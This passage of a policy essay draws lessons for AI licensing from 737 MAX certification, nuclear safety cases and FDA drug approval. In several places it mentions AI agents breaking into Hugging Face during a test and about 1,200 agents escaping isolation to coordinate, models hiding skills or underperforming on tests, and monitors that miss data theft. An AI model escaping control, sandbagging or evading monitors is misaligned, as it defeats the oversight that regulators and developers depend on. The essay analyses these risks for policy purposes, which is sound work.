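Delegation can't be the whole explanation, since the FAA has also used it for aircraft with excellent records. Boeing's representatives had expertise that the FAA lacked, and in 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. But such concerns stayed inside Boeing. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to point out significant changes, and Boeing didn't flag MCAS as one.

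More government experts would have helped only if their managers had listened to them. In at least one case, FAA managers overruled their own specialists on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787. Senate Commerce Committee staff also found that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times even while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

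### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. Before delegating certification of a critical design feature to a manufacturer, the FAA has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The FAA also approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and can fine managers who interfere with them. Another section of the Act led the FAA to ask manufacturers for clearer records of failure modes and pilots' response times.

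The Act kept delegation, and some of its reforms have been slow or incomplete. The inspector general's website still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including an update to the Changed Product Rule. Congress had set a two-year deadline after which the FAA couldn't certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Two unfinished versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

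### What carries over to AI

American state laws on AI already rely heavily on developers' own assessments. The MAX case suggests that a regulator can leave much of the testing to the developer but shouldn't let the developer decide how dangerous a new feature is. A developer could describe a new training method as a small addition to an existing model, much as Boeing described MCAS. The regulator would need to judge the whole system after each major change and see any test results that contradict the developer's danger rating.

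Aviation's continuing approval also transfers fairly well to AI. Approval would last only while the developer reported significant changes and complied with any directives, which would fill the gap that the UK draft bill leaves after training. This suits the chartering system in the US ban bill better than the outright prohibitions in the UK draft, but Parliament could still apply it to models that the draft permits.

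Directives could work faster for AI than for aircraft, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can update every copy at once. But if a developer has published a model's weights, it can't update the copies other people have downloaded. A directive also has to require a fix that works. Telling staff to watch an AI agent more closely would repeat the FAA's mistake if the agent acts faster than they can respond.

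The probability classes are much harder to transfer, because nobody has reliable failure rates for the parts of an AI model. Copies of a model also share weights and may make the same mistake, so their failure rates can't be multiplied as if they were independent. Under the FAA's standard, an agent and a monitor built from the same model would count as one component unless the developer could show that they fail independently. The unit is also a problem, because a failure rate of one in a billion per task means about one failure a day if a model handles a billion tasks a day.

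### Learning from accidents and near misses

Aviation differs from AI most in how it could learn from accidents. Even the worst crashes left the rest of the industry intact, and investigators could examine the wreckage and flight recorders. If a superintelligent system escaped control, there might be nobody able to investigate. Aviation technology also changed slowly enough for the lessons to stay relevant. A warning device designed after crashes in the 1970s remained useful for decades, whereas AI developers replace their best models within months.

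To some extent, AI developers can learn from smaller incidents and near misses instead of waiting for a catastrophe. For example, METR reconstructed much of what OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody died. Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators can also recreate the situation many times, changing one detail each time, if the developer keeps the model and its logs.

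Near misses are most useful when the eventual disaster would be a larger version of the same failure. That is plausible for hacking, where today's models already get into real systems. It's less plausible for a model that hides an ability until it is strong enough to escape control, since weaker models may never show that pattern. A near miss can also give people false comfort if they credit the safeguards when luck prevented the disaster.

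Even a clear near miss helps only if the right people hear about it. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, and the next crew took off without knowing how the previous crew had handled the fault.

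An AI reporting system would therefore have to work within hours for some incidents, and reports would need to include what stopped the problem as well as what went wrong. The system should also pass warnings between rival companies, and NASA's role should go to a body that can't punish the people who report.

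## What does nuclear regulation show?

Nuclear regulators license one company to run a plant on one site. They can halt the project at several points before it produces any power, and at each point the company has to persuade them that the next step is safe. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a design and then let the manufacturer build thousands of copies. Critics have complained for decades that nuclear regulation costs too much, and both Britain and the United States are now reforming their systems.

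### From design to demolition

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site for it. This assessment is voluntary, but ONR won't accept a licence application for a new power station unless the applicant arranges some review of the design.

The company that will run the plant then applies for a site licence. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the applicant must show that it has a suitable site and the staff, training and management to run a reactor safely. After licensing, ONR sets "hold points", typically before the company pours the first safety-critical concrete, brings in nuclear fuel or starts the first chain reaction. The company must submit more evidence to get past each one.

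American nuclear plants traditionally needed a construction permit from the NRC and later a separate operating licence. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply instead for a combined licence that covers both, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*.

| Stage | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Optional assessment in up to three steps, generally valid for ten years | Optional certification, or review as part of an application |
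| Construction | Site licence, then ONR's permission to start | Construction permit or combined licence |
| Start-up | Permission at further hold points | Operating licence, or a check that the plant matches its combined licence |
| Operation | Licence has no end date | Licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by 20 years at a time |
| Periodic safety review | Normally at least every ten years | No direct equivalent |
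| Closure | Company stays responsible until no danger from radiation remains | Company normally has 60 years after shutdown to clean up the site |

In a British periodic safety review, the operator compares an ageing plant with current standards, looks for wear and plans improvements for the next decade. In the United States, the NRC relies on continuous inspection instead, and concentrates on ageing when an operator asks for a licence extension. To impose a new requirement on an existing plant, the NRC generally has to show that the safety gain is substantial and worth the cost. Britain therefore puts more of the burden on the operator to justify leaving an old plant as it is.

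### Goals and prescriptions

British site licences typically carry the same 36 conditions, most of which set a goal and let the company decide how to meet it. Condition 23, for example, requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. American rules are more prescriptive. One has long required ordinary water-cooled reactors to keep the metal tubes around their fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if a cooling pipe breaks.

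The American and British approaches differ in degree, since the NRC also has general design criteria and ONR publishes long guides for its inspectors. But an American applicant knows in advance the standards a design must meet, at least for a familiar type of reactor, while a British applicant has more freedom to propose something new and less certainty about what ONR will accept.

Goal-setting also depends on inspectors who can tell a good argument from a bad one. ONR helps pay for its inspectors by charging applicants and licence holders for its work. A new AI regulator would have few such inspectors at first, so it would probably need to prescribe more than ONR does and relax its rules later.

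### What goes into a safety case

A nuclear safety case is a structured argument that has to cover each stage of an installation's life, according to ONR's *Safety cases*. It is usually a large set of documents. The operator owns it and is supposed to use it every day, because the limits and maintenance schedules that staff follow come from it.

The core of a safety case is a chain of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about safety, an argument explains why the claim should be true, and the evidence consists of test results, calculations and operating records. ONR gives the example of a claim that a reactor's fuel will stay intact, and so contain its radioactive products, during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The table completes this example and shows it alongside an AI developer's claim that a model lacks the first precursor skill in the UK draft bill.

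| Part | Reactor fuel | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The fuel stays intact in normal running and foreseeable faults | The model can't independently break into a defended company network |
| Argument | The fuel's metal tubes fail only above a certain temperature, and the reactor shuts down before they reach it | A break-in requires several steps, and the model fails at the first even with good tools and extra training |
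| Evidence | Furnace tests, computer calculations checked against experiments, records from similar reactors | Attempts on test networks, attempts after fine-tuning, expert review of the logs |
| Assumptions | The tubes match the tested ones, and the sensors work | The testers got the model's best performance, and the model didn't hold back |
| Resulting limits | Maximum power, regular pump tests | No further training or new tools without retesting |

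British law also requires operators to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators therefore have to consider further improvements in a reactor's safety case even if the plant already meets every numerical limit. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer might have to explain why it hadn't filtered its training data, even if the model had passed the hacking test.

### How convincing is an "inability" case?

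Researchers call the AI example an inability argument because it depends on the model being unable to do harm. The UK AI Security Institute has published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template splits this into the claims that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even with its safeguards off, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

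Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took a fragment of this template with seven components and calculated how sure a developer would need to be of each. If the whole argument fails when any one component fails, and the components are independent, the probabilities multiply:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

To have 95% confidence in the conclusion, a developer needs 99.3% confidence in every component. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70%. These figures cover only a fragment of one safety case. A developer could do better by supporting the same claim with several separate lines of evidence, so that one mistake wouldn't invalidate the whole argument. The confidence levels are also hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues experimented with using language models in place of the expert panel that estimates them, which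 makes the process repeatable but not necessarily accurate.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, which has long specialised in safety cases, make a more basic objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. The template, for example, goes straight from evidence to the claim about new kinds of attack, with no argument in between. Most AI safety cases also focus on the decision to release a finished model, so the model counts as safe because its developer looked for problems and didn't find any. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because it was designed carefully throughout and also passed its final tests.

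This criticism suggests that it would be useful to combine two kinds of evidence about precursors. The precautions in section 13 of the UK draft, such as filtering data and checking what training rewards, would provide evidence from development, and hacking tests would provide evidence about the finished model. Neither kind is very convincing alone, since someone can undo the filtering and a model can underperform on a test.

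Developers also need to distinguish what a model can't do from what it refuses to do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses refusal training to support a claim that a model can't cause serious harm, no matter how anyone modifies it. But fine-tuning easily removes refusals, so they are weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

The leading developers may no longer be able to make an inability case for hacking, because the best OpenAI models take over the institute's hardest test network every time. They would have to argue instead that they can control a model that has the skill. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, some from the institute, describes how this might work for an AI agent used inside a company. A team of testers builds versions of the agent that try to steal data, and the company measures how often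 its monitoring stops them. Such a case could support an application under the US ban bill if the regulator allowed such systems at all. It would help much less under the UK draft, where section 13 is meant to stop the skill from improving.

### When safety cases become paperwork

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but a review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had set out to show that the aircraft was safe, without seriously looking for ways in which it wasn't. Only one computer terminal gave full access to the document, and the staff who operated the aircraft at its home base didn't know it existed.

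ONR's guide for inspectors reproduces the review's list of failings, which also includes bureaucratic length and outsourcing to consultants who have never seen the equipment. AI developers could easily repeat most of them. They could also have the model write its own safety case, with little effort and at any length. ONR already expects nuclear operators to disclose significant uses of AI in their safety cases. An AI regulator should probably go further and require that people who don't work for the developer and have their own budget try to prove the case wrong.

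### Calculating the risk of a meltdown

Nuclear engineers also estimate how likely a serious accident is, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They start with an event that could lead to trouble and multiply its frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years, its backup generators all fail in 1 of 1,000 such cases, and in 1 of 10 of those the staff can't restore power before the fuel overheats. The frequency of damage to the reactor core by this route is:

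1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/200,000 per year

Adding up every route the engineers can identify gives the plant's total core-damage frequency. A common international target for existing plants is no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. The world has about 440 power reactors, so if each only just met the target, the expected rate would be:

440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 per year, or one event in about 23 years

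Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so the target rate of about one major accident per 10,000 reactor-years implies about two accidents. There have been three: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 6,700 reactor-years, somewhat worse than the target. But when two accidents are expected, there is about a 32% chance of seeing three or more by luck, so the record doesn't refute the target rate.

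Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting damaged reactors instead of accidents gives five, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The meltdowns had a common cause, since the same tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. In the power-loss calculation, a flood like that would raise the 1 in 1,000 probability to nearly 1. Some newer designs have estimated frequencies below one in a million, which 20,000 reactor-years of experience with mostly older plants can't confirm.

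The method is more useful for finding weak points than for predicting the next accident. The first full study to use it, published by the NRC in 1975, found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had dominated safety reviews. Four years later, a stuck valve and confused operators led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

### Did the rules make nuclear power too expensive?

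Hinkley Point C is a nuclear power station under construction in south-west England. In 2016 its developer, EDF, expected it to cost £18 billion. By 2024 the estimate was £31–35 billion, in 2015 prices. EDF said that adapting its French design to British regulations had required 7,000 changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete.

A British government taskforce on nuclear regulation, led by the economist John Fingleton, published its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, in November 2025. The taskforce blamed a "fragmented" system for "conservative and costly decisions not proportionate to the actual risk being managed", as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *UK ‘most expensive place’ to build nuclear power, review finds*. It made 47 recommendations, including a single commission for nuclear regulation. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*,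 the government accepted them all in principle and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027.

ONR seems to accept part of the criticism. In June 2026 it replaced two guides on safety cases with one simpler guide. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says the aim is to return safety cases to practical use, rather than have operators write them mainly to satisfy the regulator.

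Defenders of strict regulation can point out that EDF's other recent European project, at Flamanville in France, used the same basic design under a different regulator. It started up about 12 years late, at roughly four times its original budget, and British rules can't explain that delay or overrun. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the rise in American plant costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but only partly because of safety regulations.

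Despite these findings, regulation may still explain some of the high costs. A rule that changes during construction can force workers to redo what they have built, and accountants may record the extra work as poor productivity. South Korea brought costs down by building similar reactors repeatedly, which is much easier when the rules don't change. Regulation was probably a substantial cause of high costs in Britain and America, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause everywhere.

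Weak rules can also be expensive. Japan expects to spend more than 20 trillion yen on clean-up and compensation after the Fukushima accident, and it shut down all its other reactors for a time. Before the taskforce finished, 25 civil society groups warned of the dangers of cutting safety rules and said its interim proposals lacked "credibility and rigour". But a country that builds fewer reactors may burn more coal and gas, and nuclear safety cases do not include deaths from the resulting air pollution.

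### The American overhaul

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its whole rulebook. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a deadline of nine months for proposed rules and 18 months, or 23 November 2026, for final ones. The administration also wants the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, instead of several years.

A year after the order, the NRC had finished five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more, according to ANS's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). It had also given TerraPower a construction permit for its Natrium plant. In March, officials had said they were on target to meet the president's November deadline, but in September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

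Some of the changes leave the burden of proof on companies. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes an October rule that lets companies use test data from government demonstration reactors, but still requires them to show that their own plant complies and identify any differences that could affect safety. Other changes reduce outside scrutiny. In November the NRC limited reviews by its independent committee of safety experts to new or especially important issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). That is sensible if someone can reliably tell in advance which issues are important, which Boeing and the FAA could not do with the 737 MAX.

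The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says Trump's orders have compromised the NRC's political independence, partly because the NRC has to submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh says the NRC still makes its own decisions. It's too early to tell whether the reforms have made reactors cheaper or less safe, since nobody has yet built a plant under the new rules.

### Licensing AI before it runs

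Staged permission is one feature of nuclear licensing that would transfer well to AI. A developer of precursor-capable systems could need a licence as an organisation, then separate permissions to start a large training run, use the model internally and release it. The US ban bill's charters, plans and release approvals are a rough version of this, but the bill doesn't appear to require approval before internal use.

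The stages wouldn't match perfectly. An inspector can walk around a finished reactor before any fuel arrives, but a model has no equivalent safe state, because it acquires its skills during training. The regulator would have to make its first decision with little evidence. ONR faces a milder version of this problem and accepts that an early safety case consists mostly of intentions and principles. An AI developer could start similarly, with forecasts from smaller models and a list of results that would make it stop.

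The other feature is that the developer has to prove its case. Half-hearted testing can protect a company under the UK draft, but under a licensing system the company would be refused permission. Developers would then have a reason to test thoroughly, which is probably the best argument for adding licences to the UK draft. Parliament could keep the ban on superintelligence and still require anyone training a model above a set size to show that it won't gain a listed skill.

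Periodic reviews would have to be much more frequent for AI than for nuclear plants. If AI capabilities double every four months, they would double 30 times in the ten years between Britain's nuclear reviews. Britain also requires nuclear operators to justify significant modifications between reviews, and for AI that requirement would matter more than the review interval.

### The missing failure model

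The failure probabilities used in nuclear regulation don't yet transfer to AI. Engineers can calculate a core-damage frequency because they know that a core is damaged when the fuel produces more heat than the cooling system removes. They can work backwards to the pumps, valves and power supplies that might fail, and they have decades of records on how often each one does.

Nobody has an accepted model of this kind for how an AI system escapes its developer's control or hides a skill. Before July 2026, an analyst studying OpenAI's hacking evaluation might have estimated the chance that one agent would get out of its isolated environment, but would have had little reason to include a step in which about 1,200 agents found each other on a message board. A capable model, unlike a reactor component, might also search for gaps in its safeguards.

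Developers can measure some of the later steps. A control test might show that a monitor misses 1 in 100 attempts to steal data, but the total risk also depends on how often the model will try, which no one knows how to estimate for a new model. Running more tests is a poor substitute. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only if the tests resembled real use and the model behaved the same way in both.

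This might change as researchers learn more about what happens inside models, and early risk assessments for reactors were crude too. But regulators had been licensing reactors for nearly two decades before the 1975 study. They picked a set of severe accidents, required each plant to survive them with a safety margin, and required several barriers in case one failed. An AI regulator could do much the same, for example by requiring that no single failed safeguard could let a model reach the open internet. But it would have no overall risk figure to compare with a limit, and it might spend years preparing for the wrong accidents, as reactor regulators did with large pipe breaks.

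## What does the regulation of medicines show?

A company can't give a new drug to its first volunteer until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a chance to object, and can't sell the drug without showing that it works and is safe enough for its purpose. Politicians and researchers have often proposed an "FDA for AI", but the comparison fits some parts of AI development much better than others.

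### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals. It then sends the FDA those results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trial and can halt it later if something goes wrong. An ethics board also has to approve the trial.

| Stage | Typical number of people | Main question |
|---|---|---|
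| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and what are the side effects? |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients, sometimes more | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment? |
| After approval | Everyone who takes it | Does it cause rare or slow harm? |

About nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. If a drug does well, the company files an application that can run to hundreds of thousands of pages. FDA staff reanalyse the data, inspect factories and sometimes consult outside experts. They then approve the drug for a stated use or tell the company what is missing.

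Monitoring continues after approval because trials are too small to find rare harms. If a side effect strikes 1 patient in 10,000, the probability that a trial of 3,000 people contains no cases is:

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this system "approval regulation", which combines compulsory testing with a veto. The regulator learns the results at about the same time as the company, and companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to convince than their own managers. They also have reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, since their newest drugs earn the most and they will soon need approval for another drug. Both incentives should work on AI developers, which replace their best models far more often than drug companies replace drugs.

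### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, where, in what it called research, the company had distributed samples through more than 1,000 doctors.

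Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove with well-controlled trials that a drug works, and to notify the FDA before testing it on people. It also ended automatic approval, so a drug now stays off the market if the FDA does nothing. Kelsey had kept thalidomide out under the old law, but only by objecting repeatedly.

### Fees and decision deadlines

By the 1980s patients and companies were complaining that the FDA took too long to review drugs. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months and urgent ones within six. The 12-month target was later cut to 10. For most new drugs, the review period now starts 60 days after the application arrives. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug still can't be sold until it is approved. The average review time fell from 33 months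 in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current programme ends in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA also has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews, which gives them leverage.

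Deadlines may also affect the quality of decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, meaning a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning (the most serious kind on a drug's label), compared with 3% of the others.

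The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected rates were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. Those are about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying four or five would change the result considerably.

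*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger study, found that approvals piled up before deadlines. For urgent drugs still under review, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. Drugs approved near the deadline had about three times the odds of a new black box warning and about seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the FDA rushed the last stage of review, when it settles warnings and plans for managing risks.

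Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalysed the data with corrections and extra controls, and found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Two of them had also worked on the FDA's earlier reply, so neither side is entirely detached. The rush before deadlines seems well established, but whether it caused harm remains uncertain. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which would make drugs approved near the deadline look less safe even if reviewers didn't hurry.

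An AI regulator would probably need fees too, since it would compete with very rich companies for staff. But Congress or Parliament should set the fees and targets itself, and the regulator shouldn't lose money when it takes extra time to review a worrying model.

### Approval first, proof later

In 1988 more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental AIDS drugs. Four years later the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can get this approval by showing that a drug improves a stand-in measure, such as the size of a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

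Accelerated approval gets useful drugs to patients years earlier, but it weakens the company's reason to finish testing. The confirmatory trial costs money, and a bad result could end sales. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department looked at 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials and found that trials for 35 of them had missed their original completion dates.

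Even after a drug fails a trial, removing it from the market may take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. By 2019 the confirmatory trial had found no benefit, but the manufacturer fought withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, companies must report progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Ordinary approvals have a similar weakness. A study that Carpenter and Ezell cite found that, after five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies on drugs approved in 2008.

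If a regulator let an AI company release a model before finishing its tests, and those tests took as long as they do under the FDA, the evidence would arrive after the company had replaced the model. Provisional permission should therefore expire automatically within a few months, so that the company has to produce the evidence to keep the model in use.

### Two ways to be wrong

The FDA can approve a drug it should have refused, or delay one it should have approved. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, shows how harmful the first error can be. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and colleagues later estimated that the drug caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

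Delays in approving medicines can also kill people. The FDA first approved the beta-blocker propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay against AI licensing, says that delays to beta-blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It attributes the estimate to unnamed experts, so it is hard to check.

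*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, by Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008), provides better evidence. It estimates that the faster reviews paid for by fees saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. The estimate of losses excludes harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. The study supports hiring more reviewers but not skipping trials, because these drugs had all been through them.

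Officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. People harmed by a bad drug can appear on television, but people who die waiting for a good one usually never know about it. AIDS patients were an exception because they knew which drugs they wanted and organised to get them.

The same trade-off applies to AI. Waiting for more tests is worthwhile if:

reduction in the chance of disaster × cost of the disaster > months of delay × benefit lost per month

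Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $1 billion a month, and a review would delay it by six months. If the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion, the review is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of that disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. Drug regulators can often roughly estimate both the benefits lost to delay and the harm a review prevents. Nobody yet knows whether reviewing an AI model reduces the probability of disaster by 0.6 points or by almost nothing.

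If the disaster is human extinction, the left side becomes so large that nearly any delay seems justified. Carpenter and Ezell warn against that reasoning because people can imagine a horrific outcome for almost any technology. But an AI developer may be unable to recall an escaped model the way a drug company can withdraw a bad drug, which is a good reason to accept longer delays for the few models that might escape.

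### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Researchers disagree about what such a regulator should approve. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods best suit particular applications, such as a system that reads X-rays, because testers can check whether they work. Nobody can list in advance every possible harm from the general model underneath, so the institute suggests borrowing from financial regulation for those models. It also wants developers to prove that their products bring real benefits.

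The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) makes the opposite case for the most advanced models. If schools, hospitals, banks and armies all use one model, no existing regulator is clearly responsible for it. The institute would forbid release unless the developer proved that the model was safe, secure and a net benefit to the public.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts to compare general models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, such as pacemakers. It recommends approval before a general model goes on the market, a second approval for high-risk uses, and advance notice of large training runs. It also warns that high costs could favour big companies and that the regulator might depend too much on the industry's expertise.

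Approving models for particular uses would achieve little for precursor skills, because a model that can break into networks can do so whether its developer describes it as a tutor or an accountant.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approval regulation exist yet for AI. The FDA usually knows which firms are developing drugs and which organs to watch for damage, and a trial on thousands of similar patients gives it usable statistics. Doctors and insurers also help by refusing to prescribe or pay for unapproved products. AI has few equivalents. But the FDA's system took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and lighter rules could gradually prepare for approval regulation of AI.

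ControlAI, which drafted the UK bill's outright bans, has also proposed a licensing system for the United States. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes an agency funded by fees, as the FDA partly is, that would issue three kinds of licence:

- **Training:** for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
- **Compute:** for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
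- **Application:** for each declared use of a licensed model, with automatic approval if it closely resembles one already licensed.

A data centre at the compute limit would need more than three years at full speed to reach the training limit, so the regulator would know about nearly every data centre that could train a covered model in a reasonable time. ControlAI would still ban superintelligence, so a licence could permit only less capable systems.

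### Washington's informal version

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said that White House officials were considering an order under which companies would release certain models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) linked the remark to Anthropic's Mythos model and the risk of cyberattacks. Technology companies and other White House officials objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the order Trump signed on 2 June only asks companies to give the government 30 days to review their frontier models before release.

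The voluntary system soon looked less voluntary, because when Anthropic decided to widen access to Mythos and another model, Fable, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it shut the models down for weeks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval but argues that the White House's approach was worse. The FDA at least has to give technical reasons, follow a known procedure and answer to Congress, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private without a published standard to meet.

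Cato's comparison is persuasive even for people who want much stricter rules than Cato does, because if a government is going to block dangerous models anyway, a statute can specify what evidence would lead it to allow them. Senators were working on a statute by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. However, a power to block is weaker than an approval requirement if companies can go ahead whenever officials do nothing, as drug companies could before 1962.

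### No fixed formula and no stated use

The FDA approves a particular molecule, made in a particular way, for a stated use, and the approved pill will contain the same molecule next year. An AI developer, however, may update its model every few weeks, and customers can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. Each change can alter the model's capabilities, so an AI regulator has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

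The developer of a medical device that contains AI can submit a plan to the FDA describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. An AI regulator could approve similar plans for routine updates and require a new application for any other change, such as adding a tool that lets the model run code on other companies' computers.

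A general model's lack of a stated use is harder to deal with. American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for conditions it wasn't approved to treat. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley et al., 2006) estimated that they did so in about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs. But a doctor still decides whether each patient should get the drug, and it has roughly the same effects on the body whatever it is prescribed for. Nobody makes that decision for each use of a general model, and what the model does depends on what its user asks for.

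Proof of benefit is also hard to apply to a general model, because it would have to cover everything from writing poems to designing bridges. The regulator could instead ask a narrower question about each precursor skill. For example, a company that wanted to train a model to break into networks so that the model could help defend them would have to show that a less capable model couldn't do the job.

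### Approval before training

Drugs and AI models also become dangerous at different times. A drug that fails its trials goes unused, and there is little risk that somebody will steal it. A model can be dangerous as soon as its developer runs it, which is usually long before it goes on sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so checks on models going on sale would not have prevented the break-in.

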